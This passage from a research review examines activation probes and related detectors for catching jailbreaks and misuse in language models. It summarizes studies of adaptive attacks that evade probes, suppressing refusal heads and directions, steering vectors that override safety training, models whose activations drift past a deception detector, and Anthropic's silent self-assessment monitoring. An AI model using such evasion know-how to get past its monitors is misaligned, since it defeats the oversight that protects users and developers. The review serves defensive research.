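| Spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe also flagged 0.7% of everyday coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

The story test, which Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming", is milder than the adaptive attacks that Bailey and colleagues ran. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, without feedback from the probe, and an automated grader checked that the resulting answers were still harmful. So the probe missed 42% of attacks that were not tailored to it. Replacing the probe with a language model would not have solved the problem, since Flash missed a fifth of these prompts and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a third.

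The researchers acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite Nasr and colleagues for the view that doing so may be impossible. Google deployed probes anyway. A company that has to check every request needs a cheap method, and on most of these tests the probe did about as well as a model that costs thousands of times more to run.

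### How developers answer the objection

An outsider who wants to beat a probe has to search for a prompt that works, and that search can show up as a high refusal rate. To exclude people who had joined the bounty program for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, compared with about 0.05% in ordinary traffic. Over 200 requests, an average customer would expect 0.1 refusals, while a red-teamer who met the cutoff would have more than 10. A company can suspend such an account before the attacker finds a working prompt, but experiments on a probe alone don't include this defense. Kramár and colleagues likewise suggest combining their probes with monitoring of users instead of single prompts.

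This helps less against a patient attacker, who can spread attempts over many accounts or practice on an openly released model first. Some innocent customers will also look suspicious. For example, a biologist who often asks about pathogens probably gets more refusals than average.

Developers can also repair the system after a failure. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls in 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic has since invited security researchers to report further cyber jailbreaks and proposed a framework for rating their severity. Anthropic already knew about the attack the classifier blocks, so the 99% figure doesn't show how well it would block new ones.

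Safeguards also burden ordinary users. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, on the French site Developpez.com, reported that Fable 5's safeguards were blocking security researchers' harmless requests. In September 2026 Anthropic published benchmark results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 percentage points, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Both reports concern the safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much of the burden comes from probes.

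### Monitoring without blocking

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used an additional layer that doesn't try to stop Claude's answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each answer, the system appends a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

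Unlike a probe, self-assessment has the model write its verdict as text. Both add little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and still holds the results in memory. For self-assessment, the extra compute is under 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method's verdicts on Claude Fable 5 with those of a stronger classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't reflect any misuse that both systems missed.

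Self-assessment does much worse when it is used to block answers in real time. 凤凰网 reports that it would lower attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker sees at once which wording failed and tries another. A detector's recall on recorded conversations can therefore greatly overstate how well it blocks people who are free to retry.

Anthropic instead records the flags without telling the user. Each night the system groups them by organization, and accounts with repeated serious flags go to the safety team. The attacker no longer learns whether a request was flagged, but still receives the harmful answer. This approach suits misuse that continues for days or weeks. According to the article, it uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single API customer. It offers much less protection when one answer is enough to do the damage.

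Looking for patterns across many requests is also difficult when a customer's contract forbids Anthropic from keeping conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company began a public beta of a service for such customers in November 2026. The service looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

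O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the attacker has just talked the judging model into cooperating. Probes partly share this weakness. An attacker can't persuade a probe with an argument, but the probe reads the activations of the same jailbroken model, and Bailey and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered probes' recall without being designed to. A separate classifier has its own weights and avoids this dependence if it sees the exchange, but in Anthropic's cascade the probe decides which exchanges it sees.

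## Third view: harmful content leaves signals that attacks do not remove

A language model computes its answer from its activations, so if a reader can tell that the answer is harmful, the information that shows this must be in the activations too. Supporters of the third view conclude that a detector can be robust if it reads the right signals. They argue that the attacks described so far succeeded because the probes relied on patterns that are only correlated with harm.

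### Why a detector must exist

Let $A$ be all the activations that the model computes while writing an answer, and $T$ the text of the answer. Each time the model picks a token, that token's own vector enters the first layer at the next position, so there is a function $f$ that recovers the text from the activations, $T = f(A)$. If a reader $g$ labels harmful text correctly, then $g(f(A))$ is a detector that needs only the activations and always gives the same label as $g$, so an attacker can't fool it without also fooling $g$.

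This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $Y$ records whether the answer is harmful, then

$$I(T; Y) \le I(A; Y)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Turning activations into text can lose information about harm but can't add any.

The argument applies only to detectors that read activations from the whole answer. An input-based probe reads only the end of the prompt, but the answer also depends on earlier positions and on which tokens the model happens to pick, so the end of the prompt may not reveal what the model will write.

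A more serious limitation is that $g(f(A))$ contains a complete text classifier, so it costs at least as much to run and has the same blind spots. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In the mathematical sense the messages contain the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to someone who can't. The researchers therefore define the information that a limited family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can use:

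$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A)$ is the lowest average error that any predictor in the family can reach using the activations, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without them. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the correct label.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, each independently and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the answer is harmful exactly when their signs differ. The activation then determines the label, so it carries 1 bit of information about it. But no logistic regression probe can do better than predicting a 50% chance of harm every time, so the information usable by such probes is 0 bits. A small MLP probe can extract the whole bit.

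So both sides can accept that a detector exists whenever the output is recognizably harmful. They disagree about whether a small probe can learn the signal and still find it after an attacker changes the activations. Bailey and colleagues describe the hope behind these defenses as being that harmful representations form a "compactly describable set".

The argument doesn't apply if an attacker gets the model to answer in a code that no monitor can read, because then no reader $g$ recognizes the harm. The activations might still reveal the plain content, since the model has to work out what to encode, but that depends on how the model does it.

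### Heads that jailbreaks suppress and heads that they don't

A jailbreak works if it stops the model from refusing, even if the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that refusal and harmfulness correspond to separate directions in some layers, with a similar structure in five model families. It suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal remains.

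*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* provides the most detailed evidence for a signal that survives attacks. It examines individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel (32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct), and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream.

The researchers computed the refusal direction at a middle layer as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. They then traced it back through the earlier layers to calculate how strongly each attention head pushes the model toward refusing. They compared three sets of prompts: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreak versions of the same harmful requests. Successful jailbreaks were so rare that about 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 176 usable pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 378 for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat.

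To compare a head's scores on two sets of prompts, they measured how much the two distributions overlap:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\, dx$$

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are completely separate. A head counts as sensitive to harm if its overlap between harmless and harmful requests is below 0.5. The researchers then looked among these heads for ones whose scores changed substantially between the refused request and its jailbreak version. They call such a head "adversarially compromised" if the jailbreak lowered its score and "safety-aligned" if the jailbreak raised it.

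Of the 416 attention heads in the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 21 were compromised and 17 were safety-aligned. Another 80 were sensitive to harm but changed little under attack. Most of the compromised heads were in the first four layers, and the safety-aligned heads were mainly in the middle layers. The split was similar in Llama-2.

The researchers then suppressed the compromised heads' push toward refusal while the model read plain harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 95% of the requests when 8 heads were suppressed and 99.5% when all 21 were. It complied with only 4% when 21 random heads were suppressed instead. This is strong evidence that suppressing a few heads is enough to cause a jailbreak, although real jailbreaks may also work in other ways. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, suppressing 8 heads had almost no effect, and the researchers had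 to suppress about 40 to reach a similar rate.

The evidence about the safety-aligned heads is weaker. Successful jailbreaks lowered the average strength of refusal-related activity in the middle layers by 28% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% in Llama-2. Also suppressing the safety-aligned heads reduced the remaining activity by only 14% and 18%, respectively, so most of it must have some other source.

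It is also unclear whether these heads respond to harmful content. The researchers split each head's score into a part due to the original request and a part due to the jailbreak text around it. The request had a small and roughly equal effect on both kinds of head. The jailbreak text lowered the compromised heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the safety-aligned heads' scores by about as much. So the safety-aligned heads seem to react largely to the wording of the jailbreak, which an attacker can change.

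### A detector that needs no training

The same researchers built a detector from these signals. It measures how far each head's output points in the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and expresses the result in standard deviations from the harmless average. It keeps the heads that best separate harmful from harmless prompts and averages the $m$ highest scores:

$$Z = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}m} z_i$$

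The detector flags the prompt if $Z$ is above a threshold. It uses heads of every kind, not just the safety-aligned ones. The researchers call it training-free because it involves no gradient training, but they used labeled examples to select the heads, $m$, and the threshold.

The detector was tested on ten benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The measure, macro-F1, combines missed attacks and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1. The table compares the detector with the models' own refusals and with WildGuard, a separate classifier that reads text. SALAD-Bench, WildJailbreak and HarmBench-Adversarial contain jailbreaks, while ToxicChat contains real user conversations.

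| Method | All ten | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak | HarmBench-Adversarial | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, own refusals | 0.470 | 0.270 | 0.515 | 0.737 | 0.483 |
| Gemma-2B, detector | 0.853 | 0.976 | 0.886 | 0.916 | 0.645 |
| Llama-3-8B, own refusals | 0.797 | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.864 | 0.584 |
| Llama-3-8B, detector | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.880 | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.707 |

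The Gemma-2B results show that a model can fail to refuse a prompt even though its activations clearly mark the prompt as suspicious. But the activations don't seem to reveal more than the text does. WildGuard did better than the Llama-3-8B detector on all three jailbreak benchmarks, and the detector's slightly higher average comes mostly from ToxicChat. False alarms are also a problem. The Llama-3-8B detector flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because safety systems tend to reject them.

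The researchers say the detector has "strong adversarial robustness", but none of the attacks targeted it. The benchmarks contain fixed prompts, and the jailbreaks used to study the heads were designed to get past the model's refusals. Bailey and colleagues' probes also caught most jailbreaks of these kinds until an attack targeted the probes. Both the first and the third view predict that a signal will survive ordinary jailbreaks, so its survival isn't evidence for one view over the other.

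### Traces of role-play prompts

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for similar signals in eight models. They compressed the activations at each layer into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a small classifier to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The classifier was reliable even with activations from early layers.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifier to disrupt jailbreaks. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, they skipped any layer where the classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 70%. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. They counted garbled or cut-off text as a successful defense, so some jailbreaks failed only because skipping layers broke the model's output.

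These results are only weak evidence about robustness. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play prompts and instructions to ignore the rules, and the tests included no optimized attacks, let alone any optimized against the classifier. The classifier also worked on models without safety training, such as GPT-J, so it may be detecting the style of jailbreak prompts.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes how a detector can score well just by recognizing a jailbreak template, if the harmful test prompts are wrapped in one and the harmless prompts aren't. Results for a different detector, in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), suggest how much a template can matter. Adaptive attacks never succeeded on harmful requests inside a template, but on plain harmful requests they succeeded 93% of the time without access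 to the detector's internals and every time with white-box access. An attacker could leave out the template, but would then need another way past the model's refusals.

### When the attack targets the surviving signal

On the first view, such a signal may survive only because no attacker has tried to remove it. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested this on JBShield, a detector that computes one score for toxic content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. They first attacked Llama-3-8B with text prompts optimized to suppress refusal but not to evade the detector. The toxic score still caught 93% of these prompts, which fits the third view. When they also optimized the prompts to lower the toxic score, it caught none, and 53% of the prompts both evaded JBShield and produced harmful output.

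The best reply is that a detector should read signals that an attacker can't hide without weakening the jailbreak. Derya and Sunar noticed that lowering JBShield's toxic score tended to raise its jailbreak score. They designed a replacement that makes the attacker satisfy many conditions at once. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to a group of ordinary harmless prompts ($d_+$) and to a group of ordinary harmful ones ($d_-$):

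$$M = \min(d_+, d_-)$$

A high $M$ means the prompt resembles neither group. The detector looks for prompts altered to avoid the model's own refusals, and leaves plain harmful requests to those refusals. With a target false positive rate of 5%, it caught all 164 prompts optimized against JBShield. White-box text attacks on the new detector succeeded at most 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps.

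Derya and Sunar explain this by a conflict between suppressing refusal and resembling a harmless prompt. But in their own measurements at layer 18, the prompts optimized against JBShield lay between the harmful and harmless groups. Suppressing refusal therefore seems to have moved them toward the harmless group, which makes the conflict less clear. Also, in the attack's formula as printed, the term meant to pull prompts toward the harmless group favors prompts farther from it. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment used that formula, a correct attack could do much better than 7%.

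*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) proposes a detector that, at every layer, ranks 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless, by how close their activations are to the new prompt's. Harmless prompts should have harmless neighbors throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and drift toward harmless ones. The detector flags a prompt if its sequence of rankings looks unusual for a harmless prompt.

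Zhang and colleagues' detector caught 76% of white-box text attacks tailored to it on Llama-2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B, with about 5% false positives. Three earlier activation-based detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks tailored to them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of attacks on Llama-2-7B and 13% on Vicuna-7B both jailbroke the model and escaped their detector. They multiplied the jailbreak rate by the escape rate as if the two were independent, so the true figures could be as high as 24% and 15%.

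The comparison may favor the new detector, because rankings change in jumps, so an attacker can't calculate which small change would help. Zhang and colleagues had to optimize smoother substitutes instead. The same obstacle protected Fort and Lakshminarayanan's image defense only until other researchers found a better substitute.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* describes an adaptive test of a detector on Falcon-Mamba, a language model that carries a running memory through the text instead of using attention. The signal survived, and the detector flagged all 100 text prompts optimized against it. However, the same kind of attack lowered the detector's score on a transformer, the attention-based design of most current models. The attack was also weak on Falcon-Mamba, succeeding in only 15% of attempts even with the defense switched off.

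Derya and Sunar did not test soft prompts, and Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacks also used ordinary tokens. Simpler attacks may be enough to evade detection. Derya and Sunar's detector caught only 58% of jailbreaks that a second language model had rewritten into natural-sounding text, even though none of them targeted the detector. Bailey and colleagues' generation-based logistic regression probe did much better on this type of jailbreak, perhaps because it was applied to the answer as well as the disguised request.

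## How many internal states can produce the same harmful behavior?

Derya and Sunar's detector can hold up only if an attacker has few ways to get a harmful answer. Bailey and colleagues conclude from their attacks that there are many. Their hypothesis, representational multiplicity, is that a model can produce the same behavior from many different activation patterns. It is easy to run together three claims here, which need different evidence:

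- A detector can read a concept from many different directions in the activations.
- Many different changes to the activations can cause the same behavior.
- No compact rule covers all the activations that cause it.

Detectors face a serious problem only if no compact rule covers the activations that produce the harmful behavior. If such a rule exists, a developer can look for it, however many activations it has to cover.

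### What a linear probe leaves open

An activation $h$ in Llama-3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, but the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ depends on a single number computed from them, $w \cdot h$. An attacker who keeps that number fixed can still move the activation in 4,095 independent directions. With $k$ linear probes on the same activation, the attacker has to control at most $k$ numbers, so even 100 probes leave at least 3,996 directions free.

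We can't tell from this count whether an attack will succeed. The free directions help the attacker only if some of them lead to a harmful answer. The attacker also can't set the activations directly, because the model computes them from the input.

Suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the model gives a harmful answer whenever $a + b$ exceeds 1. In the training data, the harmful examples all lie near $(1.2, 0)$ and the harmless ones near $(0, 0)$. Since $b$ hardly varies, a probe trained on this data uses only $a$ and flags anything above 0.6. An attacker who reaches $(0, 1.2)$ gets the harmful answer with a score of 0, and infinitely many other points, such as $(0.3, 0.9)$, also evade the probe. But a probe that uses $a + b$ and flags totals above 1 catches all of them. A single rule can therefore cover infinitely many harmful states, and evading one probe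 doesn't prove that all probes fail.

A short rule can still be hard to find. If an activation has 1,000 numbers and the model gives a harmful answer whenever any of them exceeds 1, the rule "flag the activation if its largest number is above 1" catches every harmful answer. But a developer who doesn't know this rule, and adds one linear probe for each attack seen so far, may need to see 1,000 attacks before the probes catch them all. Until then, new attacks keep succeeding, much as they would if no short rule existed. So although Bailey and colleagues ran 70 rounds of retraining without stopping new attacks, their result can't settle whether a short rule exists.

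### Reading one concept from many directions

The claim about reading has the oldest evidence. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to remove gender information from word vectors, so that a program making hiring decisions, for example, couldn't use it. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish male-biased, female-biased and neutral words, and then deleted the part of each vector that the classifier used. For a classifier with a single direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

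$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

A second classifier, trained on the altered vectors, could often still recover gender from another direction. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore deleted that direction too, and repeated the process for 35 rounds. Each new direction was orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. They concluded that gender information occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. *Shielded Representations* (2023) applies the same idea to classifiers with curved boundaries and also needs repeated rounds, because several boundaries can often capture the same attribute.

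*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved a comparable result against linear classifiers by deleting only the direction that separates the groups' averages. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence for multiplicity than it looks.

Deleting one direction, the difference between the averages, can have the same effect as deleting 35 classifier directions, because a trained classifier's direction usually lines up only partly with that difference. If the cosine between the two is 0.6, deleting the classifier's direction shortens the difference to $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$ of its length, and the next classifier can use what is left. If every round goes the same way, about 11% of the difference remains after ten rounds ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), and ten orthogonal classifiers have each used part of the same difference. A concept can therefore be readable from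 many directions without the model storing many separate copies of it.

### Causing one behavior with many vectors

To test whether many activation patterns cause a behavior, researchers change the activations, often by adding a steering vector at one layer to change what the model does. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post, describes a way to find such vectors without choosing a behavior in advance. The method searches for a vector at an early layer that changes the later activations as much as possible. Some of the vectors it found overrode the model's safety training.

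In a follow-up experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model with 2,048 numbers per activation, researchers started from a vector that made the model answer in code. They then searched for an orthogonal vector with the same effect, then for a third orthogonal to both, and so on. Roughly 800 of these vectors still made the model write code. The researchers also found many orthogonal vectors that jailbroke the model.

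These vectors may have more in common than their right angles suggest. The original coding vector had a length of 7, while the new ones had lengths of up to about 20 and stopped working when shortened to 7. Perhaps each one contains a small part of a single effective direction, $d$. For orthogonal vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and a direction $d$, all of length 1, geometry limits how large these parts can be:

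$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i \cdot d)^2 \le 1$$

If 800 vectors share $d$ equally, each can have a cosine of at most $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$ with it. A vector of length 20 with this cosine still moves the activation 0.7 along $d$. A vector of length 7 would need a cosine of 0.1 to move it as far.

Averaging the vectors is a rough test of whether they share an effective direction. If they do, their average should have the same effect, provided it is long enough. The average of $n$ orthogonal vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so 20 such vectors of length 20 have an average of length about 4.5. The plain average of the first 20 coding vectors just made the model refuse, but rescaled averages of coding vectors produced code again, which fits a shared direction. The evidence is mixed for the jailbreak vectors, because their rescaled averages sometimes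 jailbroke the model and sometimes made it tell a story.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about detectors than the number 800 suggests. The vectors were added at layer 8 and optimized to reproduce the original vector's effect on the activations at layer 16. A probe at layer 8 could miss many of them, but where the match was good, a probe at layer 16 would receive nearly the same activations every time. Many early states can lead to the same later state, which is a reason to probe later layers as well.

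*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason why such vectors are so plentiful. A small change $\delta$ to an activation changes the model's output by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) records how sensitive the output is to each number. Many changes have almost no effect on the output, and together they make up the null space of $J$. If a vector $v$ produces a behavior and $n$ is in the null space, then

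$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

so $v + n$ produces the behavior too. There are infinitely many such vectors, even if only one direction matters. In the two-number example, the null space contains every move that adds to $b$ exactly what it takes from $a$. Such moves fool the probe that reads only $a$, but they can't fool the one that reads $a + b$. A large null space thus explains why a probe that reads the wrong direction is easy to beat. It doesn't show that every probe is.

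Training can also change a model's activations without removing the harmful behavior. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models trained on coding tasks still wrote deceptive text, but their activations drifted until they no longer triggered a deception detector. This happened even when training did not penalize the models for triggering it.

### Several ways to switch off refusal

Earlier research suggested that a single direction determines whether a model refuses a request. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues looked for other such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They counted a direction if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and deleting it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its ordinary answers much.

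They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination of a few orthogonal basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with weights that are never negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}, \quad \text{excluding } 0$$

With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. It contains infinitely many directions, but those two vectors are enough to describe it.

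Every model tested had cones with up to five dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the 256 directions sampled from each cone worked poorly, and this happened sooner in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, going beyond four dimensions brought no further gain.

Orthogonal directions can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one refusal direction, the activations in later layers lined up less with a second direction orthogonal to it. They therefore set a stricter test than orthogonality, counting two directions as independent only if deleting either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

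Several directions came close to passing this test in each model and still suppressed refusals. Deleting more of them at once jailbroke Gemma 2 2B more often, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the standard mean-difference direction. Hard-token attacks, which use only text, also suppressed the direction they targeted and jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

This is better evidence for distinct causes than the 800 coding vectors, because the researchers checked for hidden dependence. It also suggests that there are few causes. Each further independent direction had less effect than the one before, either because the search became harder or because the model has only a limited number of such directions. Five is a tiny fraction of the 5,120 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 14B's activations, and a developer could easily monitor all five.

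But Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all their directions toward the same target answers, and they say they can't rule out undiscovered regions that also control refusal. Refusal is also simpler than the behavior a misuse detector has to catch. Models refuse in much the same way whatever the request, while harmful answers range from fraud to explosives and probably draw on many different parts of the model's knowledge. So finding a simple description of refusal doesn't mean that harmful answers have one too.

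### How far the activations can move

The activations can't take just any form while the behavior stays the same. Bailey and colleagues tested this with ordinary chats. They optimized soft prompts to keep the model's output as it was while making its activations as close as possible to orthogonal to the original ones. They measured the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one token, where $P(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $Q(t)$ the new one, it is

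$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Activations from two unrelated chats have a cosine similarity of about 0.3. To make the altered activations differ that much from the originals, the researchers had to accept a divergence of more than 100, where zero means nothing has changed. At that point the model wrote mostly incoherent text. They call this a tentative negative result because a better search might succeed.

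The result gives some support to the third view, since it suggests that a behavior needs at least some features of the activations to stay in place. However, evading a probe takes a much smaller change. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a component of 2 along the probe's direction, and the probe would score it as harmless if that component were 0. Removing the component leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{100 - 4} \approx 9.8$, whose cosine with the original activation is 0.98. An attacker may therefore need to lower the cosine only to 0.98, rather than to 0.3, which the experiment shows is out of reach for now.

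The chats in this experiment were also harmless, so the features that had to stay in place may be ones needed for any coherent answer. If so, they would not help detect harm.

### Were the beaten probes reading the topic?

A probe can also fail because it learned to detect the topic and wording of its harmful training examples instead of harmfulness itself. An attack can evade such a probe by hiding those cues, so its success is not evidence that the model has many ways to represent harm.

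Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analyzing it during an authorized investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled all 450 pairs. Schwarz trained mean-difference probes on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 openly harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions, and set the thresholds low enough to catch about 95% of other harmful requests from the same source. For comparison, Schwarz also trained two classifiers on the text alone. One used the frequencies of words and word pairs, and the other used short sequences of letters.

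Schwarz then applied all of them, unchanged, to the main set of 70 matched pairs:

| Trained on broad data | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught (pairs) | Harmless requests flagged (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes (five models) | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Word frequencies | 0.976 | 0.535 | 73% | 66% |
| Letter sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 | 79% | 80% |

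The text classifiers separated the broad data almost as well as the probes did, so near-perfect results on such data are weak evidence that a probe detects harmfulness.

The probes picked up more than the topic, since they scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But the topic also affected the scores, so a single threshold for all topics was useless. For example, if a harmful malware request scores 9 and its harmless partner 8, while a harmful fraud request scores 6 and its partner 5, any threshold that catches the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request.

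The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which Bailey and colleagues relied on to keep their probes from merely reacting to alarming words. Schwarz's results suggest that a probe can rarely flag these harmless prompts and still fail to distinguish harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic.

Other types of probe trained on the broad data missed many harmful requests instead. Logistic regression and two nonlinear designs caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests in the pairs, though they flagged no more than 21% of the harmless ones.

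Better training data helped much more. On the three models where Schwarz tried it, probes trained on some of the matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest. Probes that accounted for the normal spread of activations and were trained on about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, with no matched pairs, reached 0.943 to 0.974. With thresholds fixed in advance, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. So the activations contain a usable signal that the simpler probes missed.

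Some of that signal may still come from wording. Text classifiers trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of up to 0.955, and on the main set, adding activations to the text features gave no measurable improvement. An automated check agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels but judged only 72% of the pairs to be similar in form. Schwarz's main probes read only the prompt, not the answer, and none of the requests came from an attacker trying to evade a probe.

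The probes' reliance on topic probably explains part of the success of Bailey and colleagues' attacks, but not all of it. Their soft prompts left the harmful request in plain words, and the model still wrote about that topic, yet the scores of generation-based probes fell. If those probes were detecting the topic, the attack hid it from them without stopping the model from using it. The question would then be how many ways a model can represent a topic.

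### How to tell the explanations apart

A direct test would be to train two probes on the same model, one on broad data and one on matched pairs, and attack both with equal effort. Neither study makes this comparison, because Schwarz did not test adaptive attacks and Bailey and colleagues did not train on matched pairs. If the attacks beat only the broad probe, the earlier probes failed mostly because they relied on topic and wording.

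If both probes fail, the matched probe may have been detecting a by-product of harmful requests that plays no part in producing the answer. Researchers could check this by deleting the probe's direction from the activations during ordinary harmful requests, using a model that doesn't refuse them. If the model still answers them well, the direction was a by-product, and the attack shows little about how many internal states can produce the harmful behavior.

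The result would be more worrying for developers if the deletion ruined harmful answers and left harmless ones intact. That would mean the model normally needs the direction the probe reads to produce harmful answers, but can produce them without it when attacked. This would be direct evidence of a second way to produce the behavior, though it wouldn't show how many more there are or whether one short rule covers them all.

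## Does hiding from a probe make the model's answers worse?

If a model has several internal ways to produce a harmful answer, the ones that a probe misses may work less well than the one the model normally uses. An attacker could then evade the probe only by accepting a worse answer. That would still limit misuse, because attackers can already run an openly released model without any safeguards. Attacking a stronger hosted model is worthwhile only if its answers, after any loss from the attack, are still better than the open model's.

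A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, and hiding the jailbreak from a probe can lower accuracy further. Suppose a model answers 80% of technical questions correctly when it is neither refusing nor under attack, 72% under a jailbreak, and 54% under a jailbreak that also hides from a probe. The jailbreak reduces accuracy by 10%, and hiding reduces the remaining accuracy by 25%, so the attacker keeps 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the original accuracy. Researchers call the first loss the jailbreak tax, and Bailey and colleagues call the second the obfuscation tax.

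### Writing database queries without being noticed

The most direct evidence of an obfuscation tax comes from an experiment on a harmless task. Bailey and colleagues built detectors for SQL, the language programs use to query databases, and then optimized soft prompts to keep the model writing SQL without triggering the detectors. They chose SQL because a computer can run a query and check the result. The task is also hard enough for Gemma-2-2b, the small open Google model they used, that any loss of ability is easy to see.

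Two of the four detectors used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

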